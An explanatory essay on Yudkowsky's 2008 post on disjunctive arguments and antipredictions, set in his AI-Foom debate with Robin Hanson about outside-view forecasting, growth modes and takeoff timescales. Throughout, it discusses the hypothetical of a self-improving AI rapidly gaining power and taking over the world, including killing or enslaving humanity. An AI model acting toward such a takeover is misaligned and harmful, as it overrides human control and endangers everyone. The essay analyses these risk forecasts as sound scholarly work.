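# Yudkowsky's "Disjunctions, Antipredictions, Etc." and Hanson's demand for reference classes (2008)

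## The 2008 debate and Hanson's demand for tested comparisons

*Disjunctions, Antipredictions, Etc.* is a short essay about forecasting events that have no close precedent, which Eliezer Yudkowsky published on the blog Overcoming Bias on 9 December 2008. He had in mind the arrival of an AI able to improve itself, which he thought might go from below human ability to far above it in less than a week. His co-blogger, the economist Robin Hanson, found this very unlikely. For about three weeks, Hanson had been objecting that Yudkowsky argued for it with new concepts of his own instead of concepts that other researchers had already tested on known cases. In the essay, Yudkowsky defended doing without such tested concepts by arguing that several separate routes lead to a sudden takeoff and that the forecast assumes less than it seems to.

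Hanson taught economics at George Mason University and was a research associate of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. He had also trained in physics and philosophy and spent nine years as a computer researcher. Yudkowsky was a research fellow at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Hanson (2011), in *Hanson Debating Yudkowsky, Jun 2011*, dates their argument on the blog from June to December 2008, and most of it took place in November and December. MIRI later collected the posts, with comments by both men, in the book *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). They debated again in person in June 2011, at the trading firm Jane Street. The audience favoured Yudkowsky by 45 votes to 40 beforehand and Hanson by 33 to 32 afterwards. Hanson drew little from the result, since contrarians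 usually win such debates.

### The terms of the dispute

A hard takeoff, or "foom", is a very fast rise of an AI from below human ability to far above it, driven by the AI improving itself. Yudkowsky credited the idea to the mathematician I. J. Good, who had suggested that a smart mind making itself smarter would set off an "intelligence explosion". A takeoff is local if it happens inside one AI or one project and leaves the rest of the world behind. The alternative is a speed-up of the whole economy, in which many firms and machines improve together and trade the results. Hanson could accept very fast growth, but he objected to the idea that it would be local.

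A forecaster who takes the inside view reasons from the parts and causes of the case at hand, such as the plan, the obstacles, and the likely course of events. The outside view sets those details aside and looks at how similar past cases, called the reference class, turned out.

The standard example is the planning fallacy, people's habit of underestimating how long their own projects will take. Yudkowsky had described it in an earlier post, *Planning Fallacy*, citing a study in which the psychologist Roger Buehler and colleagues asked students when they were 50, 75 and 99 per cent sure they would finish an academic project. Only 13 per cent finished by the first date, 19 per cent by the second and 45 per cent by the third. More detail made forecasts worse. People who described specific plans for their Christmas shopping expected to finish more than a week before Christmas, while a comparison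 group expected to finish four days before; both groups finished about three days before. Past experience was a better guide than planning. Japanese students expected to complete essays ten days before the deadline and completed them one day before, but when asked when they had finished such work in the past, they correctly said one day before the deadline.

Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994), in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, attributed the error to people building a scenario from their plan and overlooking relevant experience, which they do for their own tasks but not for other people's. Yudkowsky advised planners to ask how long similar projects had taken and to believe the answer, however unwelcome.

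So Yudkowsky accepted the outside view for essays and opera houses but objected to using it on something new. He and Hanson had already argued about this in October 2005, in a thread called *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts* on a mailing list for futurists. Hanson (2005) asked whether people overestimate technical change because they imagine the process that would produce an innovation instead of checking how long similar innovations have taken. Yudkowsky (2005) replied that nothing in the past resembled the arrival of AI closely enough to base a forecast on. Hanson then suggested a class that would include even the arrival of AI, made up of all the events that someone had predicted while insisting that nothing else was like them. A forecaster could count how many of them happened, and how soon. Yudkowsky thought that using a class made up for the occasion did not count as taking the outside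 view.

### Common ground, and two numbers

On 18 November 2008, in "Setting the Stage", Hanson listed many points on which he thought he and Yudkowsky agreed. Machine intelligence would bring almost unprecedented impact and risk. It would more likely than not arrive within a century, either through direct programming or through emulation, which means copying a particular human brain into software in enough detail that the copy behaves as the original would. Some people should already be working on how to make such machines "friendly". He thought they also agreed that long-term historical trends are suggestive of the future, "but not strongly so", although one might have expected them to differ on this point of method.

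Hanson thought emulation would come first, in perhaps two to six decades, while Yudkowsky favoured direct programming. Hanson called that a modest difference. The largest difference concerned the chance that a single hand-coded AI would go suddenly and without warning from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. Hanson put that chance at less than 1 per cent and wrote that Yudkowsky "seems to put it as over 10%". Yudkowsky's reply corrected Hanson only on who had invented the idea.

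Three weeks later, in a comment beneath *Disjunctions, Antipredictions, Etc.*, Hanson defined his own figure more narrowly, as the chance that a single AI suddenly takes over the world and is unfriendly, meaning that it kills or enslaves everybody. He added that even a 1 per cent risk is serious. So both men thought the danger deserved attention, but they kept arguing about how anyone could justify a probability for it, high or low.

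### Growth modes

Hanson had given his outside view in June, in *Outside View of Singularity*. He argued that history, over the very long run, consists of a few long eras of roughly steady exponential growth, or growth modes, separated by rare and abrupt switches to a faster mode. He counted perhaps four such switches: animal brains, humans, farming and industry. *Economics Of The Singularity*, published in IEEE Spectrum the same month, supplied most of the figures.

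| Growth mode | Began (years ago) | Doubling time | Doublings | Speed-up over the mode before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animal brains | about 600 million | not given | 16 | not given |
| Humans (hunting and gathering) | about 2 million | about 250,000 years | 9 | not given |
| Farming | about 10,000 | about 900 years | 7 | about 250 times |
| Industry | about 200 | about 15 years | 10 so far | about 60 times |

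He calculated the hunting figure, for example, from the population's growth from about 10,000 protohumans to about 4 million people over 2 million years. That is a factor of 400, or nearly nine doublings, so if growth was steady, each doubling took somewhat under 250,000 years.

Hanson projected the next growth mode by assuming that the next switch would resemble the last two. Each had taken much less time than one doubling of the old mode, so the next should take a few years at most. Each had also multiplied the growth rate by 60 to 250, so he concluded that the world economy would come to double every week to every month. But dividing the current doubling time of fifteen years, or about 5,500 days, by 60 and by 250 gives three weeks to three months. A doubling time of a week would need a speed-up of nearly 800. By December Hanson was writing of growth "two or three orders of magnitude faster",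 which fits a range of a week to a month better. If each mode lasts about as many doublings as the hunting, farming and industrial ones, the switch is already overdue. If industry lasts as many doublings as brain growth did, the switch should come by about 2075.

On either range, this is an extraordinary forecast. An economy that doubles every month grows about four-thousandfold in a year. Hanson used the outside view to predict radical change, though people sometimes assume it predicts that little will happen. He also proposed a mechanism for this growth that didn't require machines much smarter than people. Wages make up about two thirds of income in rich countries, so a machine that could do most mental work as well as a person would relieve the one shortage that affects every industry. Firms could build such workers far faster than families can raise and educate them, and the workers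 would get cheaper as computers did. Faster growth would then fund more work on computers.

The series is evidence against one machine or one project taking everything. Early adopters of a new mode do gain, Hanson wrote in *Outside View of Singularity*, but their relative gains seem to have shrunk with each switch, and he offered three reasons. Fewer generations now fit into a doubling time, so a head start has less time to compound. People have become better at copying insights, which once spread only when their holders displaced everyone else. And economies depend on one another over ever larger areas. Britain began the industrial revolution yet gained little on the rest of Western Europe, while Western Europe gained much on outsiders. He called the second and third of these fairly robust trends, and together they pointed to moderate inequality and "nothing like a basement AI taking over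 the world".

Hanson opened the November exchange by imagining a company, UberTool, that would privately use its tools to improve its tools until it could dominate most industries. He named Douglas Engelbart as the person who had come nearest to trying this. Engelbart saw in 1962 that computers could help people build better computers, and in 1968 his team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. Few groups have had such a lead on so general a technology, yet Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team dispersed. Hanson's explanation was that tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few large ones, and that the small ones accumulate across a big community of builders and users. If that also holds for AI, a lone project cannot get far ahead. This is one case, and Yudkowsky found the comparison "flabbergasting", but it shows that Hanson wanted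 the other side to give an example of the proposed mechanism having already worked.

Yudkowsky asked Hanson how surprised he would be if the series simply stopped. Hanson gave a probability of 1/4 to 1/2 that it would not continue roughly as before, and added that this would mean "one or two bits of surprise". An event with a probability of 1/2 carries one bit of surprise, and an event with a probability of 1/4 carries two. That is modest trust for a forecast about the world economy. Hanson also put the probability of a sudden takeover by a single AI below 1/100. If the series has at least a 1/4 chance of failing, the probability of such a takeover given that failure must be below 4 per cent. Hanson could not have reached that figure by extrapolating the series, because it applies to cases where the series no longer holds. His confidence had to come from elsewhere, chiefly from what economists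 think they know about how innovation accumulates and spreads.

### From past cases to tested concepts

This helps to explain why Hanson emphasized reference classes in June but made a different demand in the autumn. Yudkowsky had been contrasting "surface" analogies with reasoning about deep causes, and had treated the growth series as a surface analogy. Hanson rejected the contrast in "Abstraction, Not Analogy" on 19 November. An abstraction, in his sense, keeps some details of a thing and drops the rest, and which details to keep depends on the question.

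Hanson's example was a hammer. To calculate the energy of its blow, one needs its length, the mass of its head and the energy it loses in recoil. To see that nobody should hold it up in a lightning storm, one needs to know only that it is long and conducts electricity. Its volume and mass determine how hard it is to carry in a tool kit, while its texture and colour determine how well it decorates a wall. A mask of similar texture and colour is therefore only superficially like the hammer to someone packing a tool kit, but is like it in the ways that matter to someone decorating a wall. Whether a feature is deep or shallow depends on the purpose, so the growth series does not fail merely because it ignores what goes on inside a mind. Hanson claimed that studies of innovation and economic growth supply the right abstractions for the creation of machine minds, and that humans, farming and industry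 are "relevantly similar" when described in those terms.

Yudkowsky answered the next day that somebody still has to choose the abstraction. A thin ten-foot pin has little volume or mass but would be awkward to fit in a tool kit, so shape matters too, and one learns this by picturing an attempt to pack it. On this account, even someone who then turns to past cases starts with causal reasoning. This is a fair point about tools, but Hanson did not claim to have picked his concepts by intuition. In his comments, he described Yudkowsky's scenario as a growth speed-up caused by a wider feedback channel, in a system whose capacity depends mainly on its knowledge. He wrote that economists had models of such systems, which thousands of researchers had "vetted" over decades.

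Hanson used the word "vet" repeatedly. To vet a concept, in his sense, is to apply it to many known cases, compare it with rival concepts and data, and keep it if it yields insight that the others do not. He distinguished this from verifying, which he thought far too high a standard. Vetting is also a looser requirement than a reference class. A forecaster can apply a well-tested model of growth to an economy unlike any before it without a list of earlier cases whose outcomes could be counted, just as an engineer can apply mechanics to a new bridge.

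In "Test Near, Apply Far", on 3 December, Hanson argued that "far is just the wrong place to try new things". Companies often asked him whether prediction markets, in which people bet on future events, could forecast the distant future. He told them yes, but that doubts about the method should be settled on topics with many similar forecasts over a short time and other methods to compare. In the same way, someone who explains the great voids in the universe by a new kind of matter should first ask where nearby one could find some or make it. Hanson wrote: "It is easy, way too easy, to generate new mechanisms, accounts, theories, and abstractions." Bad theories about nearby things are eliminated when people check them against the facts. Few facts are available about distant things, so a bad theory can last as long as a good one, and its inventor cannot tell which kind it is.

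Yudkowsky tried the rule on a case from Hanson's own series. He asked how Hanson would have forecast the advent of human intelligence using only abstractions that somebody could have tested before humans existed. Hanson replied that it was very hard to say what evidence imaginary observers from that time would have had nearby, and he conceded that some of them "may well not have had enough to do a decent job". By his own count the arrival of humans was one of about four events of its kind, so he was allowing that careful observers who kept to his rule might have missed a rare and major event. But a rule that sometimes leaves a forecaster with nothing useful to say can still be the best one available. To overturn it, Yudkowsky would have needed to show that observers free to invent theories would have forecast better, rather than merely producing a thousand theories that included the right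 one.

Yudkowsky pressed harder on whether Hanson followed his own rule. Hanson's paper "Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence" put computer workers into a standard growth model. Yudkowsky read it and objected that it never considered minds faster than human ones. He asked how many new assumptions a model can contain before it no longer counts as vetted, and whether Hanson could state the criterion. Hanson answered that he had used the simplest standard approach, in which productivity rises with practice and a single quantity represents all labour, including how fast each worker thinks. This explains his modelling choices but not how many new assumptions are too many.

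When Yudkowsky raised the matter again on 8 December, in "True Sources of Disagreement", Hanson replied that specialists were in the best position to judge and offered to consult a colleague who worked on intelligence and growth. Yudkowsky was willing to hear from the colleague but doubted that the profession's norms would carry over, since all its experience was of human beings. Hanson pointed out that he had also given detailed objections to Yudkowsky's growth model. He had written a few days earlier that "there is no free lunch in vetting" and that nobody should trust an untested concept just because it would be convenient to have one.

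Yudkowsky thought the rule excluded what he wanted to discuss, which was what happens once somebody changes a mind's design. He wrote that if Hanson rejected every such possibility for lack of experience, "it doesn't leave me with much to talk about". The next day Yudkowsky posted his account of how to forecast without such experience.

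## Yudkowsky's answer: many routes, and a forecast that assumes little

On 18 November, three weeks before that post, Yudkowsky's *The Weak Inside View* (2008) sorted forecasting problems into three kinds. When every part of a problem behaves in a precisely predictable way, a forecaster can calculate a result nobody has seen before, as engineers did when they plotted the path of the first moon rocket before its launch. Yudkowsky called this the strong inside view. When a problem has much the same causes as many earlier ones, and people tend to be too optimistic about it, the outside view does better. The forecaster should expect the usual spread of results and ignore reasons for thinking this time will be different. He thought the outside view also fails when something new changes the underlying causes, because people can then only argue about which past cases are similar. For such problems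 he recommended the weak inside view, in which the forecaster traces the causes and draws "loose, qualitative conclusions" only where the support is lopsided.

Yudkowsky's example was Moore's law, the trend by which computing power per dollar doubles about every eighteen months. He would not have bet against someone who extended the trend from 2008 to 2015, since human engineers would still be designing the chips. He objected to extending it past the arrival of machines far smarter than people, as he thought the futurist Ray Kurzweil did. The trend depends partly on how fast engineers think, and all the data come from engineers with human brains. He expected progress to speed up if better-designed minds running a million times faster took over the work, but he would not say by how much, or whether growth would stay exponential.

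Yudkowsky had raised one worry about this scheme in an earlier dialogue, *The Outside View's Domain*: anyone can declare their own case to be new. Someone who has watched many people sleep can predict that the next person will sleep for about eight hours, but should be less sure about a cat, and even less sure when using sleep to draw conclusions about death. The character Plato asks whether software managers won't then claim that their project differs from all others as much as a cat differs from a human. His opponent answers that such managers are fools and that nothing can be done about it. Plato adds that the outside view may be a poor estimate and still be the best one available, which is close to what Hanson believed.

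To answer Plato, Yudkowsky needed cases in which forecasters had used both methods and the weak inside view had done better. He could not think of a historical case in which the two had disagreed, so he had no track record to offer for his method, and it was untested by Hanson's standard.

### One history, several models

On 4 December, in "Underconstrained Abstractions", Yudkowsky replied to Hanson's rule that new concepts should be tested on nearby cases first. He agreed that forecasters should check their concepts against history when they can. But he argued that a good fit is weaker evidence than it seems, because several models usually fit the same history.

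Yudkowsky again used Moore's law as his example. The record of chips fits three explanations. Computing power may grow simply as time passes. It may grow through investment in factories and research that rises even faster than computing power, so each dollar buys less progress than the last. Or it may depend on human researchers who think at a certain rate. To separate these explanations, Yudkowsky asked what would have happened if the researchers themselves had been running on the latest chips for the previous fifty years. If progress depends only on the calendar, nothing would have changed, which he found absurd. If it depends on how much thinking researchers do, chips would have improved much sooner. Nobody has run this experiment, so the historical data cannot decide between the models.

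Even a forecaster with the right model has to decide how to apply it. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec estimated the brain's computing power and used Moore's law to predict when supercomputers would match it. By his calculations, AI should have arrived by about 2008, but it had not, although supercomputers had become even more powerful than he expected.

Yudkowsky made a similar complaint about endogenous growth theory, the branch of economics that tries to explain technical progress instead of taking it as given. An influential model treats new ideas as combinations of old ones. A hundred ideas taken three at a time give 161,700 combinations, so there will always be more ideas than people to explore them. Yudkowsky pointed out that the model uses only this last claim, so any other account of where ideas come from would fit the data equally well if it also left people with more ideas than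 they could use. Hanson asked whether he meant that the whole field was useless, or only that Yudkowsky's own concepts were just as good. Yudkowsky said he was not picking on the theory, which might well be fine, and told Hanson to ask how tightly the data constrained his own concepts.

Hanson's own *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* illustrates the problem well by comparing two versions of a growth model. In the main version, technology improves at a fixed rate that he chose in advance. In the other, it improves as producers gain experience, which economists call learning by doing. He set the numbers so that both versions reproduce the world economy's doubling time of sixteen years. Then he let machines take over a little human work, by lowering the weight of human labour in production from 0.25 to 0.241. The doubling time fell to fourteen years with fixed progress and to thirteen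 months with learning by doing. When he lowered the weight to 0.24, the learning-by-doing version no longer had a steady growth rate, and growth kept accelerating.

So two models that match the same past can give very different forecasts. Hanson assumed a fixed rate of progress for his main results because he wanted conservative estimates. Even so, the economy in his model doubled every eighteen months once machines could replace human workers. Both models describe a whole economy, so neither supports a takeoff inside one project.

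### Whether Hanson kept to his own standard

In another thought experiment, Yudkowsky asked Hanson to suppose that the computers of 1970 could already run a researcher as capable as a human, at human speed. He asked whether Moore's law would have gone any differently after that, and which tested concepts Hanson would use to find out. Hanson offered his paper in response. Yudkowsky replied that a rule against untested concepts is fair only if Hanson applies it to every model, including those whose conclusions he likes.

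In "True Sources of Disagreement", on 8 December, he offered a simple model of his own alongside Hanson's. To derive the idea behind it, suppose that the speed of computers, *y*, grows in proportion to itself for every year that researchers spend thinking. With human researchers, d*y*/d*t* = *y*, so growth is exponential. If the researchers run on the computers they design, they think *y* times as fast, and each calendar year contains *y* years of thinking. The equation becomes d*y*/d*t* = *y*², and its solution, *y* = 1/(*C* − *t*), reaches infinity at the finite date *C*.

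Yudkowsky wrote down a rougher equation, d*y*/d*t* = e^*y*, which climbs even faster and also reaches infinity at a finite date. He meant the model to apply only while Moore's law would otherwise have stayed exponential, and did not take the infinity literally. He asked readers to ignore the two models' conclusions and consider only how far past experience constrained the mathematics. On that test, he thought Hanson's model could at best tie with his.

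Hanson objected that a model in which only speed counts leaves out a great deal, since companies such as Intel accept slower workers if they are cheaper or more experienced. Yudkowsky had answered this in an earlier exchange. He argued that someone with computers a hundred times faster can run a hundred times as many researchers, run the same researchers a hundred times as fast, or choose any mix of the two. They will pick whichever option works best, so the gain must be at least as large as the gain from speed alone. Hanson had then allowed that it would be reasonable to build a model that treats the speed of researchers differently from other kinds of labour, but he did not accept that Yudkowsky's version deserved the same trust as the standard models.

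### Several routes to one conclusion

Yudkowsky began *Disjunctions, Antipredictions, Etc* by asking what else a forecaster can do if checking concepts against history is not enough. He never named Hanson in the post but used Hanson's phrase "vetted abstractions".

Yudkowsky first suggested asking whether anything rules out each possibility, rather than asking what will happen. The future is hard to predict, so a forecaster should seldom find that only one outcome is possible. Picturing several outcomes also keeps people from putting all their effort into one. He admitted that picturing anything specific can bias a forecast, as it did for the people who planned their Christmas shopping in detail. He wrote that if he had seen how things turned out on a hundred planets in roughly our situation, he would be talking about those planets instead.

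Describing several possibilities makes a theory look complicated and its author look unsure. Yudkowsky quoted the psychologist Robyn Dawes on how lawyers deal with this. Even with solid evidence for each motive, a prosecutor will rarely tell a jury that the defendant killed the victim either to hide an embezzlement, or out of jealousy over a coworker, or in revenge for a blocked promotion. Lawyers prefer a single story in which everything fits together. But such a story is true only if every part of it is true, so adding a detail can never make it more probable. The conclusion of a disjunctive argument follows if any one of several premises is true, so adding another alternative can never make that conclusion less probable.

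Yudkowsky wanted his forecast of a hard takeoff to have this form. He also wanted each route to be simple, so he tested whether he could compress it into a slogan for a T-shirt after working out the details. He did not find the slogans convincing by themselves. If an argument survives the compression, however, it probably does not need all its details to be true at once. He gave three examples:

- If computing power per dollar doubles every eighteen months, what happens when computers do the research? This stands for the idea that an AI's improvements feed back into its ability to make more of them.
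- Human brains are very similar to chimpanzee brains in design, yet humans are far more powerful, so the slope near human intelligence must be steep. In other words, small improvements in design bring large gains there.
- Human brains have only four times the volume of chimpanzee brains, so imagine an AI that suddenly gets a thousand times as much hardware.

Yudkowsky called these only "to some extent disjunctive". He thought any one of them could be true while the other two were false, and that one would be enough for a hard takeoff to happen. But the last two rely on comparing humans with chimpanzees, and Hanson had objected to that comparison a few days earlier, saying that a fourfold difference in brain size was far from enough to show that evolution had not met diminishing returns. Yudkowsky argued that it did not seem to have taken anything like a thousand times as much evolutionary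 work to turn a chimpanzee brain into a human one as to make the chimpanzee brain. A commenter beneath the post pointed out that bottlenose dolphins have brains about as large as ours but have not become massively more powerful than other dolphins.

All three slogans concern how fast an AI might improve. Yudkowsky did not argue in the post that a takeoff would be local, although Hanson objected most to that part of his view.

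### Forecasts that only sound specific

Having several routes to a conclusion can make it more probable, but a startling conclusion still seems to need strong evidence. Yudkowsky meant his next idea, the antiprediction, to reduce the evidence needed. An antiprediction is a forecast that sounds startling but is close to what someone who knew almost nothing would say. It sounds startling because people's narrow experience makes a small set of outcomes look like most of what could happen.

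He explained it with a news story about a new lottery in Australia. A reporter asked a man in the street what his chances of winning were, and he answered, "Fifty-fifty, either I win or I don't." The man was following the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probability to each option when nothing favours one over another, but he mistakenly applied it to winning and not winning instead of to the possible draws. If a lottery draws six balls from 45, there are about 8.1 million combinations, and only one of them wins for a given ticket. "You won't win" is therefore a safe forecast that needs no inside knowledge, though a hopeful player may demand proof of it.

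Yudkowsky described such forecasts as close to a maximum-entropy prior, the probability assignment that assumes the least beyond what the forecaster already knows. Entropy measures how uncertain a set of probabilities leaves someone. With no other information, the maximum-entropy prior gives each of the chosen options the same probability, because that makes entropy highest. For the lottery, the way the machine draws the balls justifies choosing the combinations as the options.

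He then applied the same reasoning to aliens. Television aliens tend to have two arms, two legs and five fingers on each hand, which is a tiny part of the range of possible bodies. Predicting that real aliens will not look like humans is a bet on all the other possible bodies. Yudkowsky also "antipredicted" that aliens would have no sense of humour. He meant only that most possible minds lie outside the small region that contains humour. The claim sounds like a strange extra fact about aliens because every mind that people know well has a sense of humour.

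Carl Shulman objected to the example in a comment, arguing that traits useful to many kinds of minds should turn up often and that humans probably have a good share of them. Rhyme, for instance, may not be a human oddity, since it makes a poem easier to remember for any creature whose memory links words that sound alike. Another commenter replied that there are almost certainly many other ways to solve whatever problem humour solves, and that a mind that lives alone might gain nothing from it. This reply defends the forecast about humour, but it relies on reasons about how minds evolve. Counting possible minds is not enough, because evolution does not pick among them at random.

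### From the keyhole to the week

Yudkowsky's most important antiprediction was about the speed of a takeoff, and he had been developing it for a week. In "Hard Takeoff", published on 2 December, he argued that a self-improving AI would either stall, because each improvement led to too few others, or take off. It would improve at a pace people could follow only if diminishing returns were exactly the right strength.

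A commenter asked how Yudkowsky could call a takeoff on a human timescale unlikely when he had also said that nobody could calculate a takeoff's course. Yudkowsky answered with the asteroid Apophis. Predicting its exact path is a different problem from estimating the size of the "keyhole", the small region of space it must pass through to hit Earth. He was predicting only that "the AI will not hit the human timescale keyhole". He said people would see an AI that was either too slow to get anywhere or so fast that it went foom, and asked whether that was really so radical a prediction. Hanson quoted the comment and disputed it the next day in "Beware Hockey-Stick Plans".

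Hanson had described Yudkowsky as guessing that one AI might go from weak to powerful enough to take over the world within a few weeks. On 8 December Yudkowsky replied that a week sounds short to a human but is also 10⁴⁹ Planck intervals, a unit of about 5.4 × 10⁻⁴⁴ seconds that physicists derive from fundamental constants. A week is also long enough for processors running at 2 GHz, or two billion steps a second, to carry out 10¹⁵ operations one after another. He suggested that his thesis would have sounded less shocking if he had stated it in operations.

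The next day he turned the change of units into a forecast. Any AI that goes foom at all, he wrote, will probably do so in fewer than 10¹⁵ sequential operations or in more than 10¹⁹, because the range between them "isn't all that wide a target". That means less than a week or more than a century. An AI that needed more than a century would lose to one that needed less time, which leaves the week. His conversions are correct:

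| Quantity | In seconds | In other units |
|---|---|---|
| One week | 604,800 | about 1.1 × 10⁴⁹ Planck times |
| 10¹⁵ operations at 2 GHz | 500,000 | about 5.8 days |
| 10¹⁹ operations at 2 GHz | 5 billion | about 158 years |
| Age of the universe | about 4.4 × 10¹⁷ | about 8 × 10⁶⁰ Planck times |

The number of processors makes no difference to these times, because the operations run one after another. Yudkowsky thought the target narrow because he measured it in powers of ten. The range from a week to a century and a half covers about four of them, out of about 61 between the Planck time and the age of the universe. He saw nothing special about that part of the scale except that humans, whose neurons fire at most about 200 times a second, happen to operate on it.

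Yudkowsky's argument had changed by this point. In the "Hard Takeoff" post, he expected a sudden takeoff because self-improvement feeds on itself. In the keyhole comment, he added that people mistake the small range they know for the whole universe, where even livable temperatures are rare. The timescale argument of 9 December used only this second reason, and measured the human range on a very long scale. He called it "a pretty naive version of the timescale story" and used it to show how a forecast that assumes almost nothing can sound amazing. One commenter had read the opening of the 9 December post, which advised considering several possibilities, as a sign that Yudkowsky was changing his position, and complained that he had gone straight back to a single prediction. The commenter also complained that he kept offering arguments that a foom was possible as if they proved it inevitable.

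Yudkowsky's summary was more cautious. An antiprediction supported by several simple arguments made him feel "slightly less nervous" about leaving tested concepts behind. He also thought this gave enough reason to distrust generalisations drawn only from human experience, which would include Hanson's growth modes.

### How sure to be

He finished with three questions he used to judge the strength of his predictions. The first was what he thought he knew and why he thought he knew it, since nobody has observed the future and any confidence about it must have some other source.

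He also asked himself how worried he was that he would one day have to write an excuse. If he was not worried, he evidently believed the prediction as an ordinary fact and should find out why. A commenter called Unknown soon predicted that somebody would build a superintelligent AI without paying any attention to friendliness, that the world would not end, and that it would be interesting to hear Yudkowsky's excuses. Yudkowsky offered to take $10 immediately and pay back $1,000, adjusted for inflation, if this happened. Unknown sent the money and Yudkowsky confirmed the bet. Leaving interest aside, Yudkowsky could expect to profit only if the chance of Unknown's outcome was below 1 per cent. But the bet was about whether such an AI would be safe, not how fast it would improve.

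Finally, he asked how indignant he would feel if nature answered his clever analysis with "So what?" He had used this test in *The Weak Inside View*, where he wrote that he would be "downright indignant" if a superintelligence made slower progress than human engineers. In the new post he compared the feeling to reading that Mars had begun to orbit the Sun in squares, or, as a somewhat weaker case, that banks were charging negative interest on loans. A commenter replied that this had already happened, at least briefly, and linked to a *New York Times* report of 10 December. During the financial crisis, investors had accepted a slightly negative return on short-term US government debt, so they were paying to lend. This is close enough to a bank paying its borrowers to show the weakness of the test. Yudkowsky's sense of what would be shocking came from years in which interest rates had stayed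 above zero, and he had just warned his readers against trusting such narrow experience.

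## Does the probability argument work?

Yudkowsky never calculated how likely a takeoff was to miss the range between a week and a century, but the sums are simple. A 2 GHz processor running since the universe began would have completed about 10²⁷ operations. Suppose a takeoff could need any number of operations from one to 10²⁷, with every power of ten equally likely. The range from 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁹ covers four of the 27 powers, so a takeoff has about a 15 per cent chance of landing in it. That agrees with Yudkowsky's remark that the target is not very wide. But other ways of assuming very little give quite different answers. Neither he nor Hanson made these calculations:

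| Probability spread evenly over | Less than a week | A week to 158 years | More than 158 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Powers of ten, from the Planck time to the age of the universe | 80% | 7% | 13% |
| Powers of ten, from one operation to the age of the universe | 56% | 15% | 29% |
| Powers of ten, from 10¹² to 10²⁰ operations | 37.5% | 50% | 12.5% |
| Years, from zero to 1,000 | 0.002% | 16% | 84% |

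*Disjunctions, Antipredictions, Etc.* describes a scale that starts at the Planck time, and this scale suits the forecast best. But 34 of its 61 powers of ten cover times too short for a 2 GHz processor to finish one operation, so more than half of the probability goes to outcomes that cannot happen. If the scale instead runs from about eight minutes to 1,600 years, the supposedly narrow target gets half the probability.

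Counting in powers of ten makes sense because someone with no idea how long a takeoff lasts should think 1 to 10 weeks about as likely as 10 to 100 weeks. An even spread over 1,000 years would put 90 per cent of the probability on takeoffs of more than a century, which is a strong opinion to hold without evidence. A forecaster who counts in powers of ten still has to choose a shortest and a longest time, because infinitely many ranges can't all be equally likely. In a lottery, the drawing machine determines the possible outcomes and their probabilities, but the limits for a takeoff have to come from beliefs about how an AI would improve itself, such as how many operations it needs to find and test a change, or whether it must wait for new chips.

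In *Hard Takeoff*, Yudkowsky (2008) did give a causal reason to expect extremes. He argued that self-improvement should either peter out or explode unless diminishing returns are exactly right. To test this, suppose an AI's ability *y* grows as d*y*/d*t* = *ky*^*p*, where *k* is its starting rate of improvement and *p* is the strength of the feedback. If it starts by improving at 100 per cent a year, a millionfold gain takes about 2,000 years when *p* is 0.5, 14 years when *p* is 1, and one year when *p* is 2. Moderate changes in feedback therefore change the time by powers of ten, which supports his choice of scale. But the starting rate matters just as much. At 100 per cent an hour, the same three gains take 83 days, 14 hours and one hour. At 100 per cent a year, *p* would have to exceed 50 to bring the whole takeoff under a week. A forecaster therefore needs some idea of how fast an AI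 would be improving when the takeoff begins, and cannot get that from indifference.

### Less than a week, or more than a century

In December 2012, a reader on LessWrong, the forum that by then hosted Yudkowsky's posts, objected that "less than a week or more than a century" might be an antiprediction, but that "less than a week" needed further evidence. Yudkowsky had addressed this in half a sentence of his post, saying that a slow AI "will be trumped by one of a shorter timescale".

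Whether this argument works depends on what makes takeoffs fast or slow. Suppose each takeoff has a 56 per cent chance of lasting less than a week, as on the scale that starts at one operation. If five AIs take off and their speeds are unrelated, the chance that at least one is that fast exceeds 98 per cent. But their speeds may depend mainly on something they share, such as how hard it is to improve a mind. Then the takeoffs will be all fast or all slow, and the chance stays at 56 per cent however many AIs there are.

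Yudkowsky also limited the forecast to an AI "that FOOMs at all". Someone who thinks a foom has a 2 per cent chance of happening can accept that any foom would take less than a week, and still give a foom that fast only a 2 per cent chance. The antiprediction therefore cannot settle whether the chance of a sudden takeover is below 1 per cent, as Hanson thought, or above 10 per cent, as he took Yudkowsky to think.

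### Hanson's replies to the earlier versions

Hanson's two main objections were to earlier versions of the timescale argument. They also apply to the antiprediction of 9 December, which he did not answer directly.

In "Beware Hockey-Stick Plans", on 4 December, Hanson replied to Yudkowsky's comment that an AI would miss the human timescale "keyhole". He imagined a company that wants a million dollars and has studied a great many models of demand for its product, almost all of which show demand growing either much more slowly than the interest rate or much faster. Slow growth would lose most of the money and fast growth would earn billions, so the company calls itself a great investment even if the chance of fast growth is only 0.1 per cent. Hanson objected that very few million-dollar investments have ever returned billions, and that investors are right to doubt such forecasts even if those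 forecasts "in some sense occupy half of an abstract model space".

Yudkowsky replied that the vast majority of AIs would not grow like this, but that Microsoft and Google had, so no universal law rules it out. Companies slow down because of poor incentives, regulation and the difficulty of running large organisations, and he saw no reason for a single mind to have these problems. Hanson agreed that things sometimes explode, but denied that finding models with an explosion in them was much help in predicting whether one would happen.

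They also disagreed about whether self-improvement was anything new. Hanson wrote that growth in one part of an economy often makes other growth easier. Cheaper transport, for example, widens markets, which lets firms specialise, including those that improve transport. Yudkowsky wanted to reserve the word "recursive" for a new loop, in which the results of a process redesign whatever drives it, as when minds begin to make minds. The distinction seems sound, since cheaper transport doesn't redesign engineers' brains. But it doesn't show that the new loop would be strong, which is what Hanson doubted.

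In "What Core Argument?", on 10 December, Hanson quoted Yudkowsky's remark from two days earlier that a week is 10⁴⁹ Planck intervals. He said he felt like the woman in a Monty Python sketch who agrees to give up her liver after hearing how vast the universe is. He then estimated how much an AI's capability would have to grow for it to take over the world in about a week. He reasoned that the world has about 10¹⁰ people, so the AI would have to become roughly that many times as capable as one person, and it would start out far less capable than a person. He guessed at more than twenty orders of magnitude of growth, "or sixty doublings". Twenty orders of magnitude is actually about 66 doublings, or one every two and a half hours for a week.

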